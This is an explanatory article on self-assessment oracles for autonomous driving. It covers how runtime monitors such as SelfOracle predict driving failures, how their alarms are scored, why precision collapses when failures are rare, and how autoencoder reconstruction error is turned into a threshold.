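# Self-assessment oracles: predicting at runtime when a self-driving system is likely to fail

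## What is a self-assessment oracle, and what does it predict?

A self-assessment oracle is a program that runs alongside the software driving a car and predicts, while the car is moving, whether that software is about to fail. It continually computes a risk score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, so that a human driver or a fallback system has a chance to act before the car hits something or leaves the road.

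Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, illustrate the need for an oracle with DAVE-2, a neural network from the chip maker NVIDIA that computes a steering angle from a front camera image. DAVE-2 learned to steer in a simulator in sunny conditions, then drove four laps of a track: in sun, in light rain, in sun again, and in heavy rain at night. In the light rain the car stopped following the centre of the road, and in the heavy rain at night it drove off the road. DAVE-2 still produced a steering angle for every image, as this kind of network always does, and the angle alone doesn't show whether the image was clear or dark and streaked. The researchers' oracle, which used only the camera images, gave a frame in sun a score of 0.0137, one in light rain 0.0267 and one from the rainy night 0.0588.

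### Two designs of driving system

The information available to an oracle depends on the design of the driving system. A modular system passes information through a chain of components. Perception turns camera, radar and laser readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds, planning picks a path for the car, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can debug or replace one component without changing the rest, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes as the main advantage of this design. Apollo, the open-source system from the Chinese company Baidu, is modular.

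An end-to-end system learns to map sensor data to steering, or to a planned trajectory, as one problem. DAVE-2 is a minimal example that takes in an image and outputs a steering angle. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that "end-to-end" no longer implies a lack of internal structure in newer systems. UniAD, for instance, still detects and tracks objects, maps the road and forecasts motion, but its designers organised all of those tasks around the final plan.

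The modules of a modular system exchange readable messages, which an oracle can monitor. In DAVE-2, an oracle can read only the image, the steering angle and the latent representation, meaning the numbers the network computes in between. This difference also affects how far the research applies, because much of the work on oracles uses DAVE-2 and similar small networks that keep to a lane on a simulated track. Applying those results to a 2026 planner requires further argument.

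### What the oracle has to predict

Stocco and colleagues use the term "self-assessment oracle problem" for the task of monitoring a driving system's confidence at runtime, early enough to predict future failures. In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines if a program's output is right. An ordinary test oracle checks the output afterwards against a known right answer, but a self-assessment oracle has to predict a failure before it happens, without a known right answer. If it misses a failure, the result may be a fatal crash, while a false alarm mostly annoys the people in the car.

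Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, define the oracle as a function $\mathcal{G}$ that takes the recent signals $c_t$ at time $t$ and returns a risk score $s_t = \mathcal{G}(c_t)$ between 0 and 1. The oracle raises an alarm when $s_t \geq \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the threshold. The score represents the risk of a collision within the next three seconds. They took that figure from studies of seat belts that tighten before a crash, and warn that three seconds may not be enough time to prevent a crash.

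Stocco and colleagues define failure by what the whole vehicle does. A driving network fails in a given situation if its outputs cause the system containing it to break one of that system's requirements. The requirement could concern comfort, such as not jerking the wheel, but they consider only collisions and leaving the road. They judge the vehicle's behavior because errors in individual steering angles are hard to define. A digit-reading network is clearly wrong if it labels a 7 as a 1, but nobody knows the single correct steering angle for a new stretch of road. The right angle for a sharp bend depends on the car's speed, and several slightly different lines through the bend are fine. Even if someone knew the best angle, they would still have to decide how large a deviation counts as an error.

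An experiment by Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, gives good evidence for judging the whole car. They tested each of three steering networks in two ways on 90 simulated scenarios. In the open-loop test, they ran the network on a fixed sequence of images and compared its steering angles with those the simulator gave as correct, based on the shape of the road. They accepted an average error below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car, so each angle changed what the camera saw next, and they accepted a drift of up to about one metre from the centre of the lane. They meant the two limits to match, since a car travelling at 30 km/h covers 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds and drifts roughly a metre sideways over that distance if its heading is 2.5 degrees off.

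The two verdicts disagreed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the scenarios for the three networks. In 150 of the 152 conflicting cases, the angles looked acceptable but the car left its lane. An oracle that looked for wrong angles would have missed one scenario in which the error stayed below one degree on every image, but the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre because small errors in the same direction add up.

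Stocco and colleagues count a failure only if the network's outputs caused it, whereas Cheng and colleagues count every collision involving the monitored car, whoever caused it. If another driver hits the monitored car while it waits at a red light, the collision counts as a failure only under the second definition. Success rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even when the simulator and roads are the same.

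### Unfamiliar, uncertain, about to fail

Research on runtime monitoring often slides between asking whether an input is unfamiliar, whether the model is uncertain, and whether the car will fail.

Unfamiliarity describes how much the current input differs from the training data, and an unfamiliar input is usually called "out-of-distribution". It doesn't depend on the quality of the driving network, so a rainy night is equally unfamiliar to a well-trained network and a badly trained one if both learned from the same images. Uncertainty does depend on the particular network. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tests one way to measure it, which is to train several copies of the network from different random starting points and see how far their steering angles spread. Failure concerns how the car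 behaves in traffic over several seconds.

Suppose a car's driving network was trained only on summer images, and the car comes to a straight, empty road with dry tarmac and snow on the fields. The image is unfamiliar, but all the copies of the network steer straight ahead, so the measured uncertainty is low, and the car will not fail. Now suppose the same car is on a sunny motorway, where a lorry in the next lane is about to cut in with too little room. The image is ordinary and the copies agree again, but the car is going to crash.

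*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives similar evidence from outside driving, using a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. Heavily brightening the pictures cut the network's accuracy from 94% to 38%, but it still classified one brightened picture of a cat correctly. It also misclassified an unaltered picture of a frog. A monitor that rejects everything unfamiliar would have rejected the correct answer and accepted the wrong one. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018) suggests, as a partial remedy, counting unfamiliarity only in the parts of the image that matter for the task, so that snow on the fields would not affect the score.

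A model's uncertainty is not a safe substitute for a failure prediction either. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that classification networks are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar data, and that a model can also do badly on rare inputs even when conditions have not changed.

Guérin and colleagues want researchers to judge monitors by whether they catch the model's errors, meaning inputs $x$ for which the network's answer $f(x)$ differs from the true answer $\Omega(x)$. This seems right for image classification. Steering has no $\Omega(x)$, so a monitor for a self-driving car has to be judged by whether it catches failures in what the car does. The more recent *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates monitors of operating conditions,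 of unfamiliar data and of model errors, and tries this scheme out on runway detection for landing aircraft. Even monitors of model errors do not predict whether a vehicle will crash.

Stocco and colleagues describe the original oracle's score as an estimate of the driving network's confidence, but it measures how unfamiliar the input is. Grewal and colleagues point out that the oracle's only link to the driving network is the training images the two share, which makes it less sensitive to defects inside the network, such as those caused by poor training settings. It can still predict failures well when unfamiliar conditions cause them. Such conditions usually caused the failures in the 2019 experiments, because the researchers had added rain, snow, fog and darkness for that purpose.

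### What an oracle watches, and what it learns from

Camera images are the easiest signal to use, because an oracle that reads them needs no access to the driving system and works with any design. An oracle can instead read the network's internals, which lets it detect faults that don't show in the image but ties it to that network. In a modular system, it can read the modules' outputs: the detected obstacles, their forecast paths, the planned path and the control commands. It can also track the vehicle's state, such as its speed and position in the lane, or use a description of the scene that lists the road users, their movements and the road layout. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), sorts external monitors similarly, by whether they analyse a model's input, internal representation or output.

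*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) notes that a monitor on the road has only what the car's own perception supplies. An oracle that relies on a scene description, such as the list of detected objects, will therefore miss any pedestrian that perception has missed. In a simulator, the experimenter can give the oracle everyone's true position, which may make it look better than it would in a real car. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by running Apollo's full perception on simulated sensor data.

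Oracles also differ in what they learn from. Some learn only from nominal driving and treat departures from it as suspect. Stocco and colleagues chose this approach because developers cannot know unexpected conditions in advance, and would use any recordings of them to train a better driver. Other oracles learn from labelled failures. Cheng and colleagues trained theirs on simulated runs, including 33 collisions in a motorway scenario and 110 at an intersection. Such an oracle can learn the pattern of a dangerous cut-in on a sunny day, which an oracle trained only to recognise normal weather would miss. However, it has much less basis for predicting a crash that resembles none of its examples.

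### Recall, false positive rate, precision and AUROC

The counts below come from Stocco and colleagues, who tested one version of their oracle monitoring three driving networks in simulated bad weather and darkness. Each item counted is a stretch of about three seconds.

| | A failure followed | No failure followed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 405 | 1,027 |
| No alarm | 121 | 7,622 |

Recall, the share of failures that the oracle flagged, was 77% (405 of 526). The false positive rate, the share of safe stretches that it flagged, was 12% (1,027 of 8,649). Precision, the share of alarms that were followed by a failure, was 28% (405 of 1,432). Most alarms were false even though the oracle caught most failures, because there were about sixteen safe stretches for every dangerous one.

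Recall means little by itself, since an oracle that always raises the alarm has a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 100%. A stricter threshold lowers both rates. With one, the same oracle had a recall of 56%, a false positive rate of 5% and a precision of 32%. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. This oracle had an AUROC of 0.924, even though its precision at the less strict threshold was only 28%.

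### Hand-written safety rules

Engineers were measuring danger on the road long before anyone trained an oracle to do it. Time-to-collision, which Hayward introduced in 1972, is still the most used measure, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026). In its simplest form, it is the distance to the car in front divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. Two cars 30 metres apart with a closing speed of 10 metres per second will collide in three seconds if neither driver reacts. The measure's weakness is that it assumes neither driver will react. When two cars travel at the same speed, the time-to-collision is infinite, even if they are two metres apart on a motorway.

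Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) closes this hole by assuming the worst. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at the company Mobileye as a mathematical reading of the legal duty of care. Its aim is that the car never causes an accident, since no car can guarantee that it will never be in one. The rule for following another car, as *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) sets it out, demands a gap of at least

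$$d_{min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, on the pessimistic assumption that it is accelerating at $a$. The third is its stopping distance from the speed it has then reached, if it brakes at only $b_{min}$. The last term subtracts the stopping distance of the front car, which brakes at its hardest, $b_{max}$. For two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, with a response time of one second and $a = 2$, $b_{min} = 4$ and $b_{max} = 8$ metres per second squared, the formula requires a gap of 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. Time-to-collision would indicate no danger at any distance, because the cars are travelling at the same speed.

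Such rules need no training data, and anyone can check why they fired, but they do less well at predicting crashes. Cheng and colleagues compared both with their learned oracle on Apollo in a simulator. Each method had to predict a collision within three seconds, with its threshold set for a false positive rate of 5%. In the motorway scenario, recall was 23% for time-to-collision, 32% for RSS and 47% for the learned oracle. At the intersection, the figures were 22%, 27% and 76%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that distances and speeds just before a cut-in look much the same whether or not a crash follows, so a rule that uses only those measurements has little information for predicting a crash.

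The comparison somewhat favors the learned oracle, because its training runs came from the same two scenarios as the test runs. It is also a little unfair to RSS, which is meant to identify who is driving without due care, not to predict who will crash in the next three seconds. Still, the gap at the intersection is large, and on this evidence a car that relied on either rule alone would get no warning in most of the moments before a collision.

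## When does an alarm count as correct?

The recall figures for time-to-collision and RSS came from Cheng and colleagues, who counted an alarm as correct if it came within three seconds of a crash. Other researchers would have ignored many of those alarms as too late and accepted earlier ones that Cheng and colleagues counted as false. Choices like this affect every published score for an oracle and can easily double or halve it.

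### Labelling a drive

Stocco and colleagues gave explicit labelling rules in their 2019 study of SelfOracle, the oracle that watches only the camera images. They ran each driving network for two laps in a simulator that put the car back on the road after every failure. They recorded 10 to 12 frames a second and labelled the recordings afterwards. If the car leaves the road at frame 1,000, the labels around that failure look like this:

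| Frames | Label | Length | Effect of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 919 | Normal windows | 30 frames each (about 3 s) | Counts as false |
| 920–949 | Window before the failure | 30 frames (about 3 s) | Counts as correct |
| 950–999 | Reaction period | 50 frames (over 4 s) | Ignored |
| 1,000 | Failure | | |
| 1,001–1,060 | Healing period | 60 frames (over 5 s) | Ignored |
| From 1,061 | Normal windows | 30 frames each | Counts as false |

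The reaction period is the time in which a driver or a fallback system would have to act. If the first alarm comes during this period, it is too late and the failure counts as missed, but the alarm doesn't count as false. The oracle gets credit if it raises at least one alarm roughly four and a half to seven seconds before the car leaves the road. The healing period gives the car time to get back into its lane before scoring resumes.

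A longer reaction period requires an earlier warning, which should make failures harder to predict. Stocco and colleagues tried several lengths and were surprised that the scores fell only slightly, even with about six seconds between the alarm and the failure. They warn that their tracks may partly explain this. The simulator built up the rain, fog or darkness gradually over a 60-second cycle, so the images were already unusual well before the car failed. There would be no such early signs if a lorry suddenly cut in.

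A longer alarm window gives the oracle more chances to predict a failure. If the normal windows grow too, it has more chances to raise a false alarm in each one. A longer healing period excludes more failures from the count. With the lengths above, a failure within 140 frames (about 13 seconds) of the previous one is excluded because there is no room for its own window. Failures that came close together probably explain much of the difference between the 765 failures in the recordings and the 526 in the results.

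The rule for counting consecutive false alarms affects the false positive rate even more. Stocco and colleagues count only the first false alarm in an unbroken run, because they assume that it hands the car over to a driver or a fallback system. Their results allow a rough estimate of the effect. They list 16,242 normal windows for one weak version of the oracle that never raised an alarm at the stricter threshold, but only 8,649 for the version with a false positive rate of 12%. If the missing 7,593 were all windows in which a false alarm was continuing, then together with the 1,027 false alarms that were counted, this version was raising an alarm in 8,620 of the 16,242 normal windows, or 53%, on the same drives. On this estimate, each false alarm lasted around 25 seconds.

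### Scoring frames and whole drives

Cheng and colleagues label single frames. If $t_{col}$ is the time of the first collision in a drive, the frame at time $t$ gets the label

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 0 < t_{col} - t \leq 3 \text{ seconds} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

There is no reaction period, so an alarm one second before the crash counts as correct. One six seconds before counts as a false alarm, although Stocco and colleagues would have counted it as correct.

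Recall per frame combines how many crashes the oracle warned of and how long each warning lasted. Suppose one oracle warns one second before every crash, and another warns three seconds before a third of the crashes and misses the rest. Both have a recall of 33%. The first is useful only if one second is enough time to brake.

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by scoring whole drives. Cheng and colleagues also did this, counting a collision as detected if the oracle flagged at least $J$ frames in a row during the last three seconds before it. For comparison, they ran SelfOracle on Apollo with its threshold set for a false positive rate of 5% per frame. In the motorway scenario with $J = 1$, SelfOracle detected 97.3% of the collisions and their own oracle detected 81.3%. However, SelfOracle flagged only 30.6% of the frames in the three seconds before a collision, and its precision was 16%.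 With $J = 10$, SelfOracle detected 12.0% of the collisions and their own oracle detected 34.7%.

The 97.3% is much less impressive than it looks, because random flags could score almost as high. The test set has 59 unsafe frames for each collision, so the frame rate was about 20 per second, and a false positive rate of 5% allows one wrongly flagged frame every second. A device with no camera that flagged one frame in twenty at random would have a $0.95^{59}$, or about 5%, chance of missing all 59 frames before a collision, so it would "detect" 95% of the collisions. Random flags would almost never produce ten flagged frames in a row, even though ten frames last only half a second. Cheng and colleagues count a safe drive as falsely flagged if a single frame in it triggers a warning, so the random device would also flag nearly every safe drive. A detection rate for whole drives therefore means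 little without the share of safe drives that the oracle flagged.

A false positive rate of 5% per frame is very different from one of 5% per three-second window. When 5% of frames are wrongly flagged, about 5% of windows contain such a frame if they all come in long runs, but nearly all windows do if they are scattered at random.

Overlapping windows also complicate scoring, because one event can produce several nearly identical examples. *BATON* (2026), a benchmark built from logs of people driving with driver assistance on real roads, starts a new five-second window every half second. It therefore also scores each event once, using the highest score from any of its windows. One model predicted when drivers would switch the assistance on. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was 0.222 per window and 0.091 per event. Random guessing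 would score about the share of positive cases, which was 14.8% of the windows but only 3.7% of the cases in the event count. The model therefore did 1.5 times as well as guessing per window and 2.5 times as well per event, even though its area per event was lower.

Grewal and colleagues' 2024 retest of SelfOracle shows most clearly how much the protocol matters. They looked for an alarm one, two and three seconds before each failure, and counted false positives only on sunny laps. With DAVE-2 driving in extreme weather and the threshold set for 1% false alarms in nominal driving, SelfOracle had a recall of 100%, 96% and 89% at one, two and three seconds, and a precision of 70% to 73%. In the original study, it had a recall of 55% and a precision of 37% with the same network, kinds of weather and threshold setting. The recordings were not identical, but the change in rules is probably the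 main reason for the improvement. The alarm could now come later, and alarms in bad weather no longer counted as false positives when no failure followed.

Whether an alarm counts as correct depends on the definition of failure as well as the timing. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) trained monitors on the same inputs to predict failure under several definitions. AUROC was 0.900 when failure meant a plan that strayed too far from a human driver's path or hit someone, and 0.703 when it meant passing within a metre of another road user.

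### When failures are rare

All of these simulated drives had unrealistically many failures. In the bad weather that Stocco and colleagues created, the cars failed about every 80 seconds. At Cheng and colleagues' intersection, there was a collision about every 34 seconds of driving. Researchers make failures frequent on purpose, because they need failures to test an oracle, but this makes precision look far better than it would be on a road.

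Take 10,000 windows of three seconds, which is 8.3 hours of driving, and suppose that one of them comes before a failure. Give the oracle a recall of 77% and a false positive rate of 5%. (At its looser threshold, SelfOracle had this recall in bad weather and a false positive rate of 4.6% on sunny laps.) The other 9,999 windows produce about 500 false alarms, or 60 an hour. The expected number of correct alarms is 0.77, so

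$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.77}{0.77 + 500} \approx 0.15\%$$

A driver would get a false alarm every minute, and about 650 false alarms for every correct one. The driver would very likely have stopped paying attention by the time a correct one came.

To bring this down to one false alarm in the 8.3 hours, the false positive rate would have to be 1 in 9,999, or about 0.01%, which is 500 times lower than 5%. If recall stayed at 77%, precision would then be 0.77/1.77, or 44%, but in practice recall would fall too. SelfOracle's stricter setting, with its recall of 56%, had a false positive rate of 0.2% on sunny laps. Over the same 10,000 windows, that gives about 20 false alarms, or between two and three an hour. Precision is then just under 3%, which is a big improvement but still means that nearly all of the alarms are false.

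In general, if a share $\pi$ of windows comes before a failure, and the oracle has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

When failures are rare, at least half of the alarms are correct only if the false positive rate $f$ is no larger than about $\pi r$. A car that fails less often therefore needs a more accurate oracle. To keep the same precision, the oracle for a car that fails once in 830 hours needs a false positive rate 100 times lower than the oracle for one that fails once in 8.3 hours.

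Precision depends on $\pi$, so a test set full of failures inflates it. Recall, false positive rate and AUROC don't change with $\pi$, provided that the kinds of failures and safe moments stay the same, so they don't show how far precision drops when failures are rare. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives an example from outside driving, a monitor for AI agents that carry out customer-service tasks. Its precision was at least 0.97 on a test set in which 87% of the runs failed. If only 1% of runs failed, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 0.06.

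Very low false positive rates are also hard to measure. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports a monitor that raised no false alarms in 100 scenarios of normal driving, and presents this as strong evidence of reliability. By the paper's own calculation, the result only shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 3.6% per scenario. Showing with the same confidence that a rate is below 0.01% per three-second window would take about 36,000 windows without a false alarm, or 30 hours of driving. Even this assumes that the windows are independent, and windows from the same drive usually aren't.

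The calculation above treats every flagged window as a separate alarm. A driver would experience several flagged windows in a row as one long alarm, so merging them lowers the count. If the 500 windows came in runs of eight, there would be seven or eight false alarms an hour instead of 60. Precision per alarm would still be about 1%, and the false alarms would last just as long in total.

Developers can also filter out brief alarms. *LSRE* (2025) describes a monitor that wrongly flagged 8.29% of frames in 30 minutes of normal driving in the CARLA simulator. A filter that stops the alarm from flickering on and off cut this to 0.98%. Such a filter usually delays correct alarms too, because an alarm must persist before it counts.

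A more practical way to report results is to fix the number of false alarms per hour and measure how many events the oracle catches. *BATON* does this for moments when drivers took back control from the assistance system. At one false alarm an hour, the best model caught 28% of these takeovers, even though its inputs included the driver's braking and steering just beforehand. Without those signals, and with at least a second to go before the driver acted, models caught at most 2%. These figures show how hard it can be to catch events under a realistic limit on false alarms. They don't measure how well failures can be predicted, because drivers take over for many reasons.

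Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, predict something closer to a failure, namely whether an end-to-end system's plan would collide with another road user in a recording of real traffic. They fixed the recall and measured the precision, instead of limiting the false alarms. When the best version of their monitor caught 30% of UniAD's colliding plans, 93% of the plans it flagged did collide. Precision fell to 37% when the monitor had to catch 70% of the colliding plans.

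How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after each one. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates, for robot monitors, the false alarm rate at which acting on the alarms does as much harm as good. In one set of tests, the robot failed in 14% of its attempts, far more often than any car on the road. Even so, the break-even rate was about 1%, and the monitor's rate was about 7%. A needless chime on the dashboard does much less harm than a needless emergency stop on a motorway, so no single false alarm rate is right for every oracle.

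### False alarms and near misses

So far, an alarm has counted as false whenever no failure followed. This rule is harsh because a recording shows only one of the ways the drive could have gone. If an oracle correctly judges that the car has a 20% chance of crashing at a certain junction and raises an alarm, that alarm counts as false four times out of five, even though the oracle made no mistake.

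In a simulator, researchers can go back and try some of the others. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICSE 2026) does this with a tool called Foresee, which searches a failure-free simulated drive for moments when something nearly went wrong.

Foresee lists the vehicles that came within 10 metres of the monitored car and the pedestrians who came within 50 metres. It then checks which of them crossed the car's path, and how closely. For those that didn't, it slightly alters the car's speed and rate of turn, projects several new paths, and checks whether any passes within two metres of the other road user. It ranks the risky moments by these categories and by whether a vehicle or a pedestrian was involved, and breaks ties by distance, closest first.

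Foresee cuts a clip around each top-ranked moment, with three or five seconds on either side, and makes four altered copies of each clip. In some copies it replaces a nearby road user with another of the same type, such as a car that accelerates differently, and in others it changes the steering of the nearest vehicle. Then it runs the copies with the driving system in control and counts the collisions.

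The main tests used InterFuser and TransFuser, two systems that learn to drive from camera and laser data, on up to 120 routes through one CARLA town. Naziri and colleagues removed the routes on which the car had already failed. They then compared Foresee's choice of moments with two alternatives, keeping the clipping and altering the same. One was to pick moments at random, and the other was to pick those with the highest SelfOracle scores. With ten-second clips and up to four moments per drive, the average numbers of collisions over three repetitions were:

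| Driving system | Random choice | SelfOracle | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 33 | 65 | 94 |
| TransFuser | 21 | 23 | 28 |
| Both | 53 | 88 | 122 |

Foresee found 38.09% more failures than SelfOracle and 128.70% more than random choice. Most of the gain came from InterFuser. With TransFuser, Foresee found 21% more failures than SelfOracle and 37% more than random choice, and the researchers call these statistical effects small or very small. Naziri and colleagues also ran Foresee on Apollo, without comparing it to SelfOracle or random choice, and found 30 new failures in 144 test runs. In most of these failures, the car swerved to avoid a vehicle drifting into its lane, began to weave, and hit a wall, a pole or a bench.

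To see how many collisions there were to find, the researchers also altered and reran a clip around every second of InterFuser's drives. This took about 43 days of computing across both clip lengths and three repetitions. The ten-second clips produced 233 collisions. Foresee had found about 40% of them, and it found roughly four times as many collisions per hour of simulation as the exhaustive search.

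Closeness alone was a poor guide to these moments. When Naziri and colleagues used only Foresee's first step, which lists whoever came near, InterFuser had 30 collisions from 335 clips, compared with 93 from 274 with the full ranking. They also trained a classifier to predict which encounters would turn into crashes, using time-to-collision, distance and relative speed. Its precision ranged from 12% to 41%, depending on the traffic situation. Hand-written rules based on the same measurements also gave weak results.

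All of these drives had ended safely, so ordinary scoring would have counted every SelfOracle alarm in them as false. Yet with InterFuser, altering the drives at the moments SelfOracle scored highest led to twice as many collisions as altering them at random moments. At least some of its "false" alarms would probably have marked near misses. With TransFuser there was almost no difference, so this result doesn't justify treating false alarms in general as near misses. Even with Foresee's choice of moments, only about 7% of the altered runs ended in a collision.

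A collision in an altered run is better evidence of danger in the original drive when the alteration is small. Naziri and colleagues describe their changes as slight, but they report drawing the new steering value for the nearest vehicle at random from the simulator's full range. A car that suddenly turns hard into the next one can cause a crash in traffic that was safe, and about three quarters of Foresee's collisions were side collisions with other vehicles. Some of the moments that led to collisions may therefore not have been near misses.

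The 38.09% also doesn't show a gain in prediction at runtime. The main tests took place in sunny weather, so SelfOracle had few unfamiliar conditions to detect, while Foresee tracked the positions and movements of everyone nearby. Foresee also ranks moments after the drive is over, when data on how close each road user came is already available. It has no threshold for raising an alarm while the car is moving, and Naziri and colleagues report no false positive rate or lead time for it. An oracle could use Foresee's path projections, but it would have to rely on the car's own sensors and raise its alarm before the other vehicle reaches its closest point.

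## How can an oracle learn danger from normal driving alone?

SelfOracle learns only from uneventful drives, so it has no examples of danger. Instead, it uses how unfamiliar a camera image is as a substitute for danger, and measures unfamiliarity by how poorly it reconstructs the image.

### Copying the camera image

The idea is much older than SelfOracle. Pomerleau's 1992 paper, *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, described a small neural network that steered a real test vehicle using road images of 30 by 32 pixels. In about three minutes, while a person drove, the network learned to output both a steering direction and a copy of the image it had received. It had too few internal units to copy every detail, so it learned to copy only recurring features, such as road edges and lane markings.

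Pomerleau tested the network on a quarter-mile stretch where a single-lane road became a two-lane street. The copying error rose and fell with the steering error (the difference from how a person steered), with a correlation of 0.92. This was only one stretch of road, but Pomerleau trusted the signal enough to use it to control the vehicle's speed, driving faster when the copying error was lower.

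In that design, the same internal units produced both the steering and the copy, so a poor copy was a sign that the driving network itself was unreliable on that image. Stocco and colleagues instead make the copy with a separate network, an autoencoder. SelfOracle therefore works with any driving system that uses a camera, but it lacks Pomerleau's direct link between the copy and the steering.

An autoencoder consists of an encoder $f$, which compresses an image $x$ into a short code $z = f(x)$, and a decoder $g$, which rebuilds an image $x' = g(z)$ from the code. Training adjusts both to make $x'$ as close to $x$ as possible. An image of 80 by 160 pixels with three colour channels consists of 38,400 numbers. Stocco and Tonella (2021) report in a follow-up paper, *Confidence-driven weighted retraining for predicting safety-critical failures in autonomous driving systems*, that the best version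 of SelfOracle compressed each image into just two numbers. Such a short code cannot hold an arbitrary picture, so the autoencoder can only produce a good copy of an image that resembles its training images.

SelfOracle measures the quality of the copy by the mean squared reconstruction error. For an image of width $W$ and height $H$ with $C$ colour channels, the error is

$$e = d(x, x') = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i=1}^{W}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(x_{ijc} - x'_{ijc}\right)^2$$

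If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every pixel is off by 0.2, the mean squared error is 0.04. This error also goes up when the autoencoder gets the road right at dusk but makes the whole picture too bright. Pomerleau had instead used the correlation between the input image and its reconstruction, which ignores overall changes in brightness and contrast, because such changes also happen in familiar situations.

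To collect images of normal driving, Stocco and colleagues drove ten laps of each of three simulated tracks in sunshine, in both directions and at no more than 30 mph. Three cameras on the car recorded 124,638 images, which they used to train both the driving networks and the autoencoders. For added variety, they flipped, shifted, shaded or brightened 60% of the images in each case. This is standard practice for driving networks, but an autoencoder trained on shaded images may reconstruct dark scenes so well that the oracle misses the danger when darkness is a problem. For this reason, Stocco and Tonella later trained autoencoders without these alterations.

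### Turning the error into an alarm

Whether an error of 0.05 is high depends on which errors are usual. Stocco and colleagues therefore compute the error for every nominal image and choose $\varepsilon$, the share of nominal images they are willing to flag by mistake. They then set the threshold so that only this share of nominal images has a larger error.

The simplest method would be to sort the errors and read off the value at the right place. Stocco and colleagues argue that this is unreliable for small values of $\varepsilon$, because nominal driving produces very few large errors. If no recorded error lies above a certain threshold, the sorted list implies a false alarm rate of exactly zero, which is almost certainly too optimistic. They fit a smooth curve to the errors instead and use its tail. The curve is a gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers only and has a longer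 tail on the right:

$$p(e) = \frac{\beta^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\, e^{\,\alpha-1}\exp(-\beta e)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the shape, $\beta$ is the rate, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial beyond whole numbers. The average error under this curve is $\alpha/\beta$. Stocco and colleagues choose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the recorded errors most probable. For one of their autoencoders on DAVE-2's images, they found a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives an average error of 15/392, or 0.038, and a standard deviation of 0.010.

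If $F$ is the cumulative distribution, meaning the probability that a nominal error is at most a given value, then the threshold is

$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$$

Anyone can check the result with a printed statistical table. With a shape of 15, the quantity $2\beta e$ follows a chi-squared distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, whose 95th and 99th percentiles are 43.8 and 50.9. Dividing by 784, which is twice the rate, gives

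$$\theta_{5\%} = \frac{43.8}{784} \approx 0.056 \qquad\qquad \theta_{1\%} = \frac{50.9}{784} \approx 0.065$$

An image therefore exceeds the 5% threshold when its error is above about 1.5 times the nominal average, and the 1% threshold when it is above about 1.7 times. If the same fit applies to the rainy-night frame that scored 0.0588, that frame exceeds the 5% threshold but not the 1% one.

In the 2019 preprint by Stocco and colleagues, $\beta$ is a rate in the density formula but a scale (one divided by the rate) in the curve-fitting formula. The published version has the same mismatch. The fitting formula gives $\beta$ as the average error divided by $\alpha$, or 0.038/15 ≈ 0.0026, which is about 1/392. Anyone reproducing the fit who entered the rate, 392, as a scale would get an average error of 5,880 instead of 0.038.

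The gamma curve is also only an approximation. Stocco and colleagues justify it by assuming that each pixel's error follows a normal distribution centred on zero, with a spread that varies between pixels. The sum of the squared errors is exactly gamma-distributed if the pixels are independent and all have the same spread. Its shape is then half the number of values in the image, or about 20,000 for an image with about 40,000 values. The fitted shape is 15, which would correspond to only 30 independent values. The errors in different pixels must therefore rise and fall together, as they would when the autoencoder misplaces a road edge or misjudges the colour of the sky. The curve may still fit the histogram well, but the assumption about pixel errors is not a good reason to trust its far tail.

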